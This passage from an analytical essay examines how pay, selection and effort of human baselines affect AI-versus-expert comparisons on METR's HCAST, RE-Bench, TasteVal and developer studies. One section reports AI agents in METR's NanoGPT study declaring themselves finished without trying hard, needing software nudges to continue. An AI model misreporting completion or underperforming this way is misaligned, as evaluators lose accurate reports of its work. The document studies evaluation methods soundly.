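Early quitting could distort the efficiency measure more. When an AI system beats the expert's final score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the computing the system needed to reach that score with the expert's whole budget. If the best expert on the web-text task stopped trying after reaching an error of 3.2 in 20 of the 40 budgeted GPU hours, and an AI system reached 3.2 in 10 hours and then did better, the system would count as four times as efficient (40 ÷ 10). Measured against the 20 hours before the expert stopped trying, it would be twice as efficient.

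## Who accepts the work and who leaves

Pay affects who turns down the work or leaves, as well as how hard everyone else tries. Researchers call it attrition when people leave a study, or decline some of its tasks, after recruitment has begun. If a baseliner gives up on a task, evaluators have a recorded attempt that they can count or drop, but they have no attempt from someone who turned the work down.

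### Separating selection from effort

Suppose one group of evaluators hires people at $50 an hour for RE-Bench's chatbot task and another hires at $100. Chatbots built by the people paid $50 win 54% of comparisons on average, and those built by the people paid $100 win 62%. The higher rate may have made people work harder, and it may also have attracted better researchers who would have ignored an offer of $50. The two averages can't show how much each effect contributed, because the groups differ in both pay and membership.

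The gap is the sum of an effort effect and a selection effect:

$$\underbrace{E[Y_{100}\mid A_{50}]-E[Y_{50}\mid A_{50}]}_{\text{effort}}+\underbrace{E[Y_{100}\mid A_{100}]-E[Y_{100}\mid A_{50}]}_{\text{selection}}$$

*Y*<sub>100</sub> is the score a person reaches when paid $100 an hour, *A*<sub>50</sub> is the group that accepts an offer of $50, and *E* is an average. Neither group of evaluators has observed how the people who accepted $50 would have scored on $100. They could find out by giving some of those people a surprise raise after they had accepted. If these people then averaged 56%, effort would account for two points of the gap and selection for six. (The scores are invented.)

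Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, ran an experiment with data-entry workers hired online. Each worker chose between a randomly set hourly wage and a standard piece rate, which pays per unit of output. Before the work began, Herbst randomly selected some of the workers who had chosen hourly pay and raised their wage to the highest rate on offer. These workers now earned the same wage but had accepted different ones, so any difference in their output came from differences between the workers themselves.

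Herbst found that hourly pay reduced output, compared with the piece rate, by 8.7% of the average. Offering a 10% higher wage attracted better workers and raised the average output of hourly workers by about 0.95%. Low wages mostly attracted slower workers, who had less to gain from the piece rate.

Going from $50 to $100 an hour takes about seven successive 10% raises, so at Herbst's rate it would improve the average worker by roughly 7%. This is a rough guide, because Herbst warns that the results may not carry over to other kinds of work. Machine learning skill probably varies more than typing speed, which would make selection stronger. But Herbst's comparison adjusted only for demographics and work experience, while METR gives applicants a paid assessment task, which leaves smaller differences in skill for higher pay to select on.

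### METR's second developer study

The best-documented case of selection comes from METR's repeat of its study of open-source developers working with and without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the results as a measure of AI's effect.

The repeat study began in August 2025 with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of them had been among the 16 developers in the original study. As before, METR randomly decided which of their planned tasks the developers could use AI for, but it now paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

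| Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | $150 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned | $50 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | $50 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero change. The returning developers went from slower with AI to apparently faster, but the tools had improved and the pay had fallen in the meantime. The ten who returned for a third of the pay may also differ from those who did not return.

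METR found that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some developers also dropped tasks after METR told them not to use AI on those tasks, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

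The missing people and tasks probably had the most to gain from AI, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup. It adds that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

In an independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup across all the published data. The speedup was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The overall estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which gives some idea of the size of the bias. This guess is deliberately high, since METR thinks that less than half is missing. The true effect of the missing tasks can't be calculated, because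 nobody recorded them.

### Pay or AI?

Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that developers withdrew mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the lower pay probably contributed. Because METR did not randomly assign the two pay rates, it can't estimate how much each reason mattered.

The two causes also interact. Suppose an issue takes two hours with AI and 20 without. The developer would spend two hours on it outside the study but an average of 11 hours in the study, because METR rules out AI half the time. Submitting the issue adds nine hours of work on average and pays $550 at $50 an hour, or $61 per extra hour. At $150 an hour, it would pay $183 per extra hour. A developer who values free time at $100 an hour would submit the issue at the old rate of $150 but not at the new rate of $50.

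For an issue that takes two hours with AI and three without, the same developer would earn $250 per extra hour even at the lower rate, and would happily submit it. In general, the payment per extra hour is

$$w\,\frac{t_N+t_A}{t_N-t_A}$$

where *w* is the hourly rate, *t*<sub>N</sub> is the time without AI and *t*<sub>A</sub> is the time with it. As AI gets faster, this falls towards *w* itself. The pay cut therefore did most of its damage on the tasks where AI helps most, and it would have mattered much less if AI tools had been poor. (The calculation leaves out any dislike of working by hand, which would make developers withhold even more.)

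These developers would have done much of the work without pay, because it was their own. Baseliners have no use for their results, so the offer has to compensate them for all of their time. Pay probably matters more to baseliners than to these developers in deciding whether to accept, although METR has not published a comparison of acceptance rates at different levels of pay.

The effect on the results also differs. In the developer study, losing people who rely heavily on AI makes the measured speedup smaller. On HCAST, METR measures how long people take without AI. The remaining baseliners will be faster than average if the people who refuse are out of practice at working by hand, and slower if those people are strong engineers who adopted AI early. Nobody has measured which is more common.

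### What baseliners could earn elsewhere

METR's advertised rate of $100 an hour comes to $200,000 for a year of 2,000 working hours, and TasteVal's average of $119 an hour comes to $238,000. These are good rates for a freelance programmer, but senior researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times as much once shares are included. Someone on $500,000 a year earns $250 an hour.

The gap matters less when the task is short. A salaried researcher does not earn more by working on a Saturday, so spending eight hours on RE-Bench that day means giving up free time, not salary. Some people would do that for $800 and an interesting problem. Others have employers who do not allow outside work, so higher pay would not recruit them.

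Long tasks are harder to fit around a job. Including the reading beforehand, a typical TasteVal expert worked for 71 to 83 hours, or about two full working weeks. Jaffe and Sherburn describe their experts as having "recently worked" at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and similar places, which may mean some were between jobs. It makes sense to recruit people between jobs, because they have the same skills but more time and less income to give up. However, this group is less likely to include the researchers AI companies try hardest to keep.

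Evaluators often don't know what their recruits could earn. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools, it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each person's base salary from their employer and location. METR says it has not checked these estimates enough to be confident in them. If evaluators asked baseliners for their salaries, they could at least see whether the better-paid ones finish faster.

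### Professional networks and other motives

Personal contact can make up for modest pay. METR recruited some of its survey participants through its staff's professional networks. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, but the rate was far higher among METR's staff and their contacts. About 30% of the participants answered without payment, and the rest received $200 on average.

Contacts are also easier to vet and probably less likely to cheat someone they know. But they are not a random sample of engineers. METR's own employees reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in the survey, and METR suspects this is because they know its earlier finding that people overestimate those gains. Friends of the staff may also know what METR is measuring and have opinions about the result.

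People who believe the research matters may accept a rate they would otherwise refuse. One developer from METR's original study was torn about returning because they wanted to help provide up-to-date evidence but also liked using AI. The annotators for *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), which describes a test of AI systems' knowledge of human rights, agreed to work for an acknowledgment instead of pay. They filled in a survey form, which is much less work than 67 hours of experiments.

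The chance to contribute to AI safety could motivate METR's baseliners in the same way, since METR studies whether AI systems are becoming dangerous. This would probably improve recruitment and effort, but it could also lead baseliners to prefer a particular result. Someone who wants the public to take AI more seriously has a slight reason to be slow on HCAST, and someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated has a reason to hurry. The money at stake probably influences most people more.

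Reputation is a weak motive because Kwa and colleagues do not share most of the HCAST tasks, and the TasteVal tasks are secret too. A baseliner who finds a clever way to filter the web text presumably can't publish it or show it to an employer. On TopCoder, where members compete for a public ranking, the same idea would have brought some recognition.

### Bans on AI, recordings and long commitments

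METR's ban on AI tools in HCAST is much like a pay cut for people used to them. In METR's survey, the median participant claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If that answer is taken literally, that person would value $100 an hour without AI about as much as $71 an hour with it.

METR calls this evidence weak. The answers varied widely, with some people offering more than their entire estimated wage, and nobody had to pay what they offered. Employees also don't keep most of the value that AI adds to their work, so their willingness to pay may be a poor guide to how useful AI is. METR still expects experiments that ban AI to get more expensive as tasks take longer by hand relative to working with AI.

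A ban on AI also makes an old baseline hard to reproduce. Working without AI was almost normal for a contractor in 2024, but one hired on the same terms in late 2026 may have spent two years directing coding agents. If the new contractor takes longer, the cause may be lost practice, which a higher hourly rate would not restore.

METR's screen and audio recordings may also deter people who dislike being watched or who keep confidential work on the same computer. They probably deter more honest people than a small pay increase would attract, though they also deter people who plan to cheat.

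Long commitments further reduce the number of people who will accept the work. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for assessing compliance with AI regulation, reports that very few experts on the EU AI Act are both willing and able to do long annotation work. Machine learning has many more experts, but a 30-hour task still favours freelancers, students and people between jobs. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay to make developers more willing to follow the rules. Shorter experiments would help less on HCAST, where METR wants to measure task length.

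Jaffe and Sherburn gave their experts only a high-level summary of the problem until they had finished the reading, so the experts had little chance to turn down tasks that looked tedious or unfamiliar. METR's contractors could drop tasks. If the people who drop a task are mostly unsuited to it, the remaining baseliners are faster than the original group would have been, and the task looks shorter.

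### When the payment buys AI output

Some people who accept the work may not do it themselves. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and copying distorted text. Participants in online experiments normally do these tasks for a small payment per correct answer.

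Each model tried each task 20 times. On average, the models got 100% of the additions and 94% of the letter codes right, but only 27% on a task that required counting zeros in a table. The best models got 82.5% right across all eight tasks. At 25 cents per correct answer, 20 attempts at that accuracy would earn about $4.13, and running the model cost less than 25 cents. Even the least profitable model would have made $2.66 per task.

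Picking the best model for each task raised accuracy to 93% overall and to at least 75% on the hardest tasks. Belotti and colleagues tested models available by May 2026, so current ones would probably do better. Offering the models money in the prompt did not change their accuracy, but a bonus can make it more profitable for a person to give the task to a model.

Without supervision, HCAST's bonuses would make it very profitable to have an AI agent do the task. The baseliner in the earlier example is on $80 an hour, and the task takes four hours on average. If an AI agent finished it in half an hour, the baseliner would earn $40 in hourly pay, $160 for completion and $320 for being fastest. That total of $520 works out to $1,040 an hour, compared with $200 an hour for an honest baseliner who finishes fastest in four hours.

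Secretly using an AI agent would also distort the measurement. Three baseliners who take four, four and five hours without an agent have a geometric mean of 4.3 hours. If one of the four-hour baseliners instead uses an agent and finishes in half an hour, the mean drops to 2.2 hours. METR would then record the task as about half as long, and every AI system that completes it would get too little credit.

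Hourly pay removes the reward for finishing early, but baseliners can still be tempted to delegate the work to AI. A TasteVal expert typically earned about $8,000 and could in principle have paid a few hundred dollars to run the instructions through an AI model, then billed for the time spent waiting.

The logs suggest that the experts with the best results did not copy out a model's proposals. In their runs, they proposed about twice as many experiments as Opus 5.5 did in its runs, and the software rejected about six of their descriptions per run, compared with one every two runs for the model. Across the human runs, about 10% of rejections happened because someone accidentally submitted a half-written description. An expert who copied out a model's proposals would probably have made fewer such mistakes.

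## Whether weakly motivated baseliners make AI look equal to experts

A sceptic who hears that an AI model has matched the experts can reply that the experts weren't trying very hard. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Baseliners hold back effort, because the result matters little to them beyond the pay.
2. Better pay would draw that effort out.
3. The extra effort would improve the human result enough to matter.
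4. Nothing similar holds back the AI system.

If all four claims are true, a finding of parity overstates how well AI performs compared with experts. The claims may hold for one benchmark and fail for another, and how much extra effort matters depends on whether parity means equal time, equal score or equal cost.

### Do baseliners hold back?

The best evidence that weakly motivated baseliners make AI look equal to experts is that METR's reviewers saw people give up on HCAST tasks that seemed within their ability. But quitting makes AI models look weaker on time horizons, so a sceptic needs evidence that people who succeeded took longer than they had to, and METR's recordings can't easily show that.

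On TasteVal, experts who held back would settle for an ordinary solution. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort the final submissions by originality. It classed 20% of the experts' submissions as "tuned" (an existing recipe with adjusted settings), 72% as "composed" (a combination of published methods) and 8% as "modified" (a structural change to at least one method). Experts who only wanted to bill their hours could have tuned a standard recipe, but 80% of their submissions went further. This evidence is indirect, because combining methods takes knowledge as well as effort, but it doesn't suggest that most of the experts were holding back.

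### Would better pay draw out more?

Better pay would probably get baseliners to work more hours, as prizes did on TopCoder, but there is weaker evidence that it improves their work. Some motivation is also hard to create with money. For its study of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One needed about 70 hours to set a first record, mostly to learn the code and the submission process, and spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. A bonus might make an RE-Bench baseliner concentrate harder for eight hours, but it can't replace a year of thinking about the problem.

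If "expert" means someone like this, human baselines are too weak however much the evaluators pay. The sceptic would then be right that parity is overstated, but the cause would be that the baseliners haven't worked on the problem for long, which a bonus can't fix.

### How slow baseliners change a time horizon

Suppose a well-motivated person would take *t* hours to complete a task, but METR's baseliners take

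$$t' = a\,t^{\,b}$$

The constant *a* multiplies the time for every task by the same factor, and the exponent *b* determines whether the slowdown grows with task length. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.2, a one-hour task takes one hour, but an eight-hour task takes 12.1 hours.

Rearranging gives log *t* = (log *t*′ − log *a*)/*b*. Putting this into METR's formula for an AI system's chance of success gives

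$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{b}\,\big(\log(a\,h^{\,b}) - \log t'\big)\right)$$

This has the same form as the original, with a different slope and a different horizon. An AI system with a horizon of *h* against well-motivated people has a measured horizon of *a·h<sup>b</sup>*. If *h* doubles every *D* months, the measured horizon doubles every *D*/*b* months, and *a* has no effect on the rate.

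When *b* is 1, the measured horizon is wrong by the factor *a*, but the doubling time is right. When *b* is 1.2, a true doubling time of seven months appears as 5.8 months, so progress looks faster than it is. With the same exponent, if METR measures seven months, the true doubling time is 8.4 months. An exponent below 1 makes progress look slower than it is.

Kwa and colleagues show that forecasts are much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the current horizon. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and at one doubling every 218 days, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

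Progress has since sped up, so a constant error now shifts milestone dates even less. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. At the recent rate, horizons double every 3.6 months, so halving every horizon would delay any milestone by only 3.6 months.

A constant error matters more for a claim about one model on one day, but it would be hard to detect among METR's other uncertainties. METR (2026) suggests that correcting for random noise in the human times could cut the 50% horizons of leading models by around 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. If every baseliner worked 25% too slowly, those horizons would change by only 20%.

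The formula does not cover RE-Bench, where low effort by baseliners lowers the score that an AI system must reach. RE-Bench's seven tasks can greatly affect the time horizons of strong models. Leaving out the public tasks cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, which METR attributes to the model's high scores on RE-Bench. METR thinks those scores are legitimate, but if baseliners had worked harder and set a higher threshold, some of the model's successes would have counted as failures.

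### Does the trend survive?

Readers of Witkin's essay objected that the exact human times hardly matter if AI horizons are growing exponentially. That is true of an error in *a*, but Witkin in effect replies that *b* isn't 1, because the right specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. He adds that METR's confidence intervals are no reassurance, because METR calculated them with the human times held fixed.

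He is right about the intervals, but Kwa and colleagues also checked the human times. In one check, they multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on the spread of real baseline times. METR later said this had minimal impact on the results. In other checks, they used only the fastest or only the slowest baseliner on each task. They found the results largely robust to such changes.

Of these checks, using the fastest baseliner is the most informative about pay, because it removes dawdlers from any task that at least one person did promptly. None of the checks would detect it if all baseliners were slow and became slower on longer tasks.

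METR defends its estimate by pointing to the 10,000-fold range of its task lengths, which is 13.3 doublings. If baseliners waste no time on the shortest tasks but take twice as long as necessary on the longest, that count is one doubling too high. AI systems would then have achieved 12.3 doublings in the same period, and a measured doubling time of seven months would become 7.6 months.

The recent trend covers a much narrower range. METR's time horizon for the best models rose from about two hours in early 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026. That is only 4.3 doublings, so losing one doubling matters more.

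| Extra slowness on the longest tasks, relative to the shortest | Long-run doubling time (7 months as measured) | Recent doubling time (3.6 months as measured) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.25 times | 7.2 months | 3.9 months |
| 2 times | 7.6 months | 4.7 months |
| 5 times | 8.5 months | 7.8 months |

METR's argument about the long-run trend is therefore more convincing than Witkin's, because the trend holds even with a fivefold error. Witkin's objection is more serious for the claim that progress has accelerated, because a fivefold error on the longest tasks would bring the recent rate close to the earlier one.

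Weak motivation is unlikely to produce an error that large. People who waste no time on a two-hour task would have to spend 40 hours on eight hours of work, and METR's pay formula gives them no extra reason to waste more time on longer tasks. Mistakes in METR's estimates for tasks that nobody timed are a more likely source.

Kwa and colleagues' data include a real example of an uneven error. On SWE-bench Verified, the annotators' time estimates assumed knowledge of the code that METR's contractors lacked. The contractors tried six fixes.

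| Annotators' category | Annotators' estimate, as a single figure | Contractors' average time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| One to four hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

From the easier category to the harder one, the estimates grow 31-fold and the contractors' times only fourfold. The estimates therefore grow roughly as the contractors' times raised to the power 2.5, so horizons based on the estimates should double about 2.5 times as fast as horizons based on the contractors' times. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified, in around 70 days, as they did for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, in 143 days. This is a rough match at best, because six fixes are very few and the two sets contain different tasks.

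The gap between informed and uninformed engineers was largest on short tasks, which is awkward for Witkin's argument. If that pattern holds more widely, measuring AI against people who know the code would make progress look faster. But the annotators may have been too optimistic about easy fixes, and nobody has made the same comparison for tasks lasting several days.

### If better-motivated people succeeded more often

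Motivation has a much larger effect on the measure that *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes, the task length at which people become more reliable than the AI system.

Each success rate follows a logistic curve. If *α* is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task and *β* is how fast the log-odds fall as tasks get longer, the curves for the AI system (A) and people (H) cross at a length *t*\* given by

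$$\log t^{*} = \frac{\alpha_A-\alpha_H}{\beta_A-\beta_H}$$

If the curves are almost parallel, the denominator is close to zero and the answer becomes enormous. For example, let the AI system start 0.6 ahead on one-minute tasks. If the slopes differ by 0.03, the curves cross at 485 million minutes, or about 920 years. If they differ by 0.2, the curves cross at 20 minutes. (These figures are invented, but they illustrate how Claude Opus 4.5 got a horizon of more than 800,000 years on this measure.)

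To imitate better-motivated people, the essay keeps the human curve's starting point but makes the curve fall more gently, which raises the baseliners' chance of completing a 16-hour task from 22% to 50% or 80%. Roughly doubling people's success on METR's longest tasks cuts Opus 4.5's horizon to 35.9 minutes. In this calculation, better-motivated people fail less often but don't work any faster.

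METR's own 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. More persistent baseliners would probably raise it, because late finishers would lengthen the recorded times. Better-motivated baseliners would therefore make Opus 4.5 look slightly stronger on this measure but much weaker on the other.

The date at which AI overtakes people at every task length depends much less on the baseliners' motivation. After Opus 4.5's result, the essay's author projected early 2026 against METR's actual baseliners and late 2026 against the better-motivated ones. The essay's projections in the table predate that result.

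| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | Projected date when AI overtakes people at every length |
|---|---|
| 22% (from METR's baseliners) | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 |

The date moves so little because the essay fits a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a particular time. The curve is so steep near that point that even much better human results delay the crossing by only months. With an exponential curve, the horizon would keep growing but AI would never overtake people at every task length.

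The hyperbolic curve fit the data better, but according to the essay, this result is sensitive to which models are included. The projection also extends the human curve far beyond the tasks that people attempted. Although it is now late 2026, METR has not published results from better-motivated baseliners that could test the projection.

### How much better the TasteVal experts would have to be

Opus 5.5's final score on TasteVal was 1.14 times that of the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). If the experts had scored 15% higher, that lead would have disappeared (1.14 ÷ 1.15 = 0.99). In the web-text task, the best human cut the error from 4.0 to 3.2, and a 15% larger reduction would have brought it to 3.08.

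A score-linked bonus could conceivably produce an improvement of that size, since the experts had none. But the baseline uses only the best attempt at each task, so the bonus would have to improve the strongest expert's result, and that expert probably had the least room to try harder.

Weak motivation seems much less likely to explain the efficiency lead. Opus 5.5 was 2.30 times as efficient as the experts (interval 1.15 to 4.37), so to match it they would have had to reach the same scores with 43% of the GPU time. Better pay probably wouldn't have achieved that, because thinking harder saves only the experiments that a careful person would have avoided.

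The efficiency lead is less secure than it looks, though, because it depends partly on the experts' final scores. Suppose Opus 5.5 passes the best expert's score of 1.0 after 17.4 of its 40 GPU hours, then slowly improves to 1.14. Its efficiency is 40 ÷ 17.4, or 2.3 times the expert's. If the expert had finished at 1.07, which the model took 28 hours to reach, the ratio would be 1.4. If the expert had finished at 1.14, it would be 1. The model improves slowly in its later GPU hours, so a small difference in the expert's score can make a large difference to the ratio.

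The ratio would not move this neatly in the real calculation, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0 and then convert the result into human terms. Still, their results include a similar case, in which Opus 5.0 at medium reasoning effort finished with 1.07 times the experts' score but only 0.97 times their efficiency.

The choice of tasks may matter more than the experts' motivation. Most of the uncertainty in both leads comes from TasteVal having only eight tasks, on which the models' results vary widely. A clear score to aim at also helps the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had worked with the rule. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and experts would presumably also do worse without the rule. But the drop is much larger than any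 plausible effect of pay on the best of several experts.

### Choices that favour the human side

Using the best of several experts' scores as the baseline can more than offset a modest lack of effort. If three experts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the best score is 25% higher than the average. An AI system that scores 1.14 times the best would score 1.43 times the average, so better pay would have to raise the average expert's score by 43% to match the AI.

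RE-Bench does set its threshold at the baseliners' average score, but those baseliners had AI tools. An AI system that passes the threshold has beaten the average of people working with earlier AI. Its lead over the same people working without AI would probably be larger, though Kwa and colleagues don't estimate by how much.

### Are the AI systems held back too?

The sceptic's argument also assumes that the AI system gave its best performance. AI agents don't get bored or decide whether a bonus is worth the effort, but they do stop early. In the NanoGPT study, METR had to build software that nudged the agents to continue, because they often said they had finished without trying very hard.

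joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post from METR researchers, that evaluators often give AI systems much less labour than the people they are compared with.

| Benchmark | What the AI agents do | Difference in labour |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Improve a base language model on one GPU | Agents had 10 hours but typically stopped early; some recent ones used about 2 to 4 hours on average |
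| PaperBench | Replicate 20 machine learning papers | People had four times as long and scored about twice as high |
| WeirdML | Solve 19 unusual machine learning problems | Agents spent at most a few dollars per run, on tasks worth hundreds of dollars of human labour |

On PostTrainBench, longer runs tended to score higher, so the agents probably lost points by stopping early. The PaperBench gap may have been fair in April 2025, when the best agents stopped improving after a few hours. joelbkr expects more recent models could make good use of a much larger budget.

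Kwa and colleagues likewise found that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of the cost of a person at $143.61 an hour. They spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time trying to get the best performance from each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models got the same software with at most minor changes.

On TasteVal, an average human run cost $9,123, enough for 32 runs of Opus 5.5 at $282 each. If Jaffe and Sherburn had spent $5,000 on bonuses to improve the experts' scores, they could fairly have spent another $5,000 on the model, enough for about 17 more runs, and kept the run with the best validation score.

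In one test on six tasks, they made Opus 5.0 think more by using software that required at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. This cost 53% more than the model's ordinary maximum setting and made it 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. The model began predicting results and listing the conditions under which it would cancel an experiment, much as a more conscientious researcher might.

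Spending more on AI runs does not always help. In the NanoGPT study, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found little or nothing at low cost and then stopped improving, while newer models kept improving into the thousands of dollars. METR's researchers say they don't yet know which tasks benefit from more spending. For the better recent models, though, limited spending may lower AI results as much as weak motivation lowers human ones. A comparison that corrected only for weak human motivation would then be biased against AI.

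### Pay as a price

Comparing AI agents and people in dollars avoids having to decide what counts as equal effort. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget below which an AI agent is better value and above which a person is better value. It treats pay as the price of human work.

METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting them from the contest's 78th record, which trained NanoGPT in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on AI and GPU use over five days. METR then re-ran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. The improvements from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, each equivalent to one or two human contributions.

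To estimate the human cost, METR combined its interviews with an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It concluded that a 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It also tried a lower and a higher cost.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon of GPT-5.5 |
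|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If each 1% takes 16 hours, these costs correspond to wages of about $63, $156 and $625 an hour. Opus 4.8 is a better buy than the lowest-paid people only for the first $120, but a better buy than the highest-paid people up to $14,400.

Higher pay can therefore make people look better on score but worse on cost. If METR raised the assumed wage from $150 to $250 an hour, people would have to find each 1% in 9.6 hours instead of 16 to keep the cost at $2,400. The experiments on pay give little reason to expect them to speed up that much.

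The speedrun is also a useful check on the sceptic's argument, because its human contributors chose to enter a public contest and no evaluator had to motivate them. They have cut the training time by 57% since the 19th record, compared with the agents' gains of 1% to 1.5%. METR concludes that AI agents working alone have so far had little effect on progress in the speedrun. However, the agents started from later records, which were hard to improve on because people, and occasionally AI, had already found many of the easier improvements.

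On TasteVal, the cost curves for AI and experts may not cross. On four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted score against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts at a lower cost, so it had no expenditure horizon within the budgets they tested. Its average run cost $282, which would buy less than six hours from a contractor at $50 an hour, the lowest rate METR paid for HCAST, while the median TasteVal expert worked for 67 hours.

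## Designing and reporting pay for a fair comparison

To compare people and an AI system fairly, evaluators can get the best practical effort out of both, compare the AI system with ordinary paid work, or spend the same amount on each. The same AI system can win one of these comparisons and lose another, so evaluators have to choose one before they decide how to pay people.

### What counts as fair

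Imagine an eight-hour task like RE-Bench's chatbot task, where the score is the percentage of comparisons the chatbot wins. On ordinary pay, baseliners reach 60% on average, and with large bonuses and good preparation they reach 66%. One run of an AI system costs $40 and reaches 63%, and the best of 20 runs reaches 65%. (These figures are invented.)

| Comparison | People | AI system | Claim that the result supports |
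|---|---|---|---|
| Best practical effort | 66% | 65% | Skilled people who try hard are still slightly ahead |
| Ordinary work | 60% | 63% | The AI system beats a contractor's normal day's work |
| Equal spending of $800 | 60% | 65% | $800 buys a better chatbot from the AI system |

The case for asking baseliners for their best practical effort is that evaluators already try to get the best out of the AI system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, applies the same reasoning to people. It warns that poorly motivated experts would set too low a baseline and make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anyone who claims that AI surpasses experts needs to compare it with experts giving their best practical effort. But effort has no clear maximum. The NanoGPT contributor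 who spent roughly 500 hours thinking about ideas put in much more effort than anyone can in a day, so evaluators have to limit time and preparation and publish the limits.

Ordinary paid work is the right comparison for claims about which jobs AI could take over. Kwa and colleagues define the time horizon using the time people "typically take", which is closer to a normal day's work than to best effort. METR likewise recommends pricing human effort at the wage of the people who would ordinarily do the work. Hourly pay may not produce ordinary effort on a task whose result nobody uses, but a modest bonus could make up for that.

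Comparing people and AI at equal spending suits a research manager who has a fixed budget and can spend it on either. METR (2026) reviews ways of comparing score with cost and argues that the cost should include experiments as well as labour. Ideally, both people and AI agents should know their budget and the scoring rule in advance, because someone who expects to work for a week plans differently from someone who expects to work for a day. A baseliner's score four hours into an eight-hour attempt may therefore be lower than that of someone who knew they had only four hours.

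An average run of Opus 5.5 on TasteVal cost $282. A human expert with the same budget would spend $100 on 40 GPU hours and have enough left for about an hour and a half of work. Evaluators therefore could not sensibly match spending by cutting the human budget, and would have to spend more on the AI system instead. METR notes that if the AI system is still better at every budget, evaluators can compare how much each side spends to reach the same score.

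Evaluators should choose the comparison before they see any results, because a company benefits from a low human baseline when it wants to advertise a model's skill and from a high one when it wants to show that the model is below a danger threshold.

### Five ways to pay for the same eight hours

Suppose evaluators can spend about $800 per person on the chatbot task, and two of their four baseliners will reach 60%. The table shows five pay designs that cost about that much. It also shows what a baseliner at 57% after six hours could expect to gain from two ways of using the last two hours. Tuning the current method adds one point for certain. A new training method has a one-in-five chance of adding six points and otherwise adds nothing.

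| Design | Terms | Gain from tuning | Expected gain from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly pay | $100 an hour | $0 | $0 |
| Completion bonus | $80 an hour, plus $320 for reaching 60% | $0 | $64 |
| Score-linked bonus with a floor | $80 an hour, plus $16 for each point above 50% | $16 | $19 |
| Prize for the best score | $80 an hour, plus $640 for the winner | $0 | $128 |
| Pay for using the full time | $80 an hour, plus $160 for staying eight hours | $0 | $0 |

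The prize figures assume that the best rival reaches 62%. The predictions below are reasoning from these payoffs, not experimental results.

Under **flat hourly pay**, these decisions depend on the baseliner's own interest in the task. It does not reward working faster or trying a risky idea, and it gives nobody a reason to cheat. A baseliner who leaves early gives up $100 for each remaining hour, but loses nothing if they have other work at the same rate. The certain income makes recruitment easier, but strong researchers may prefer pay tied to their scores, much as the faster data-entry workers in Herbst's experiment had more to gain from a piece rate.

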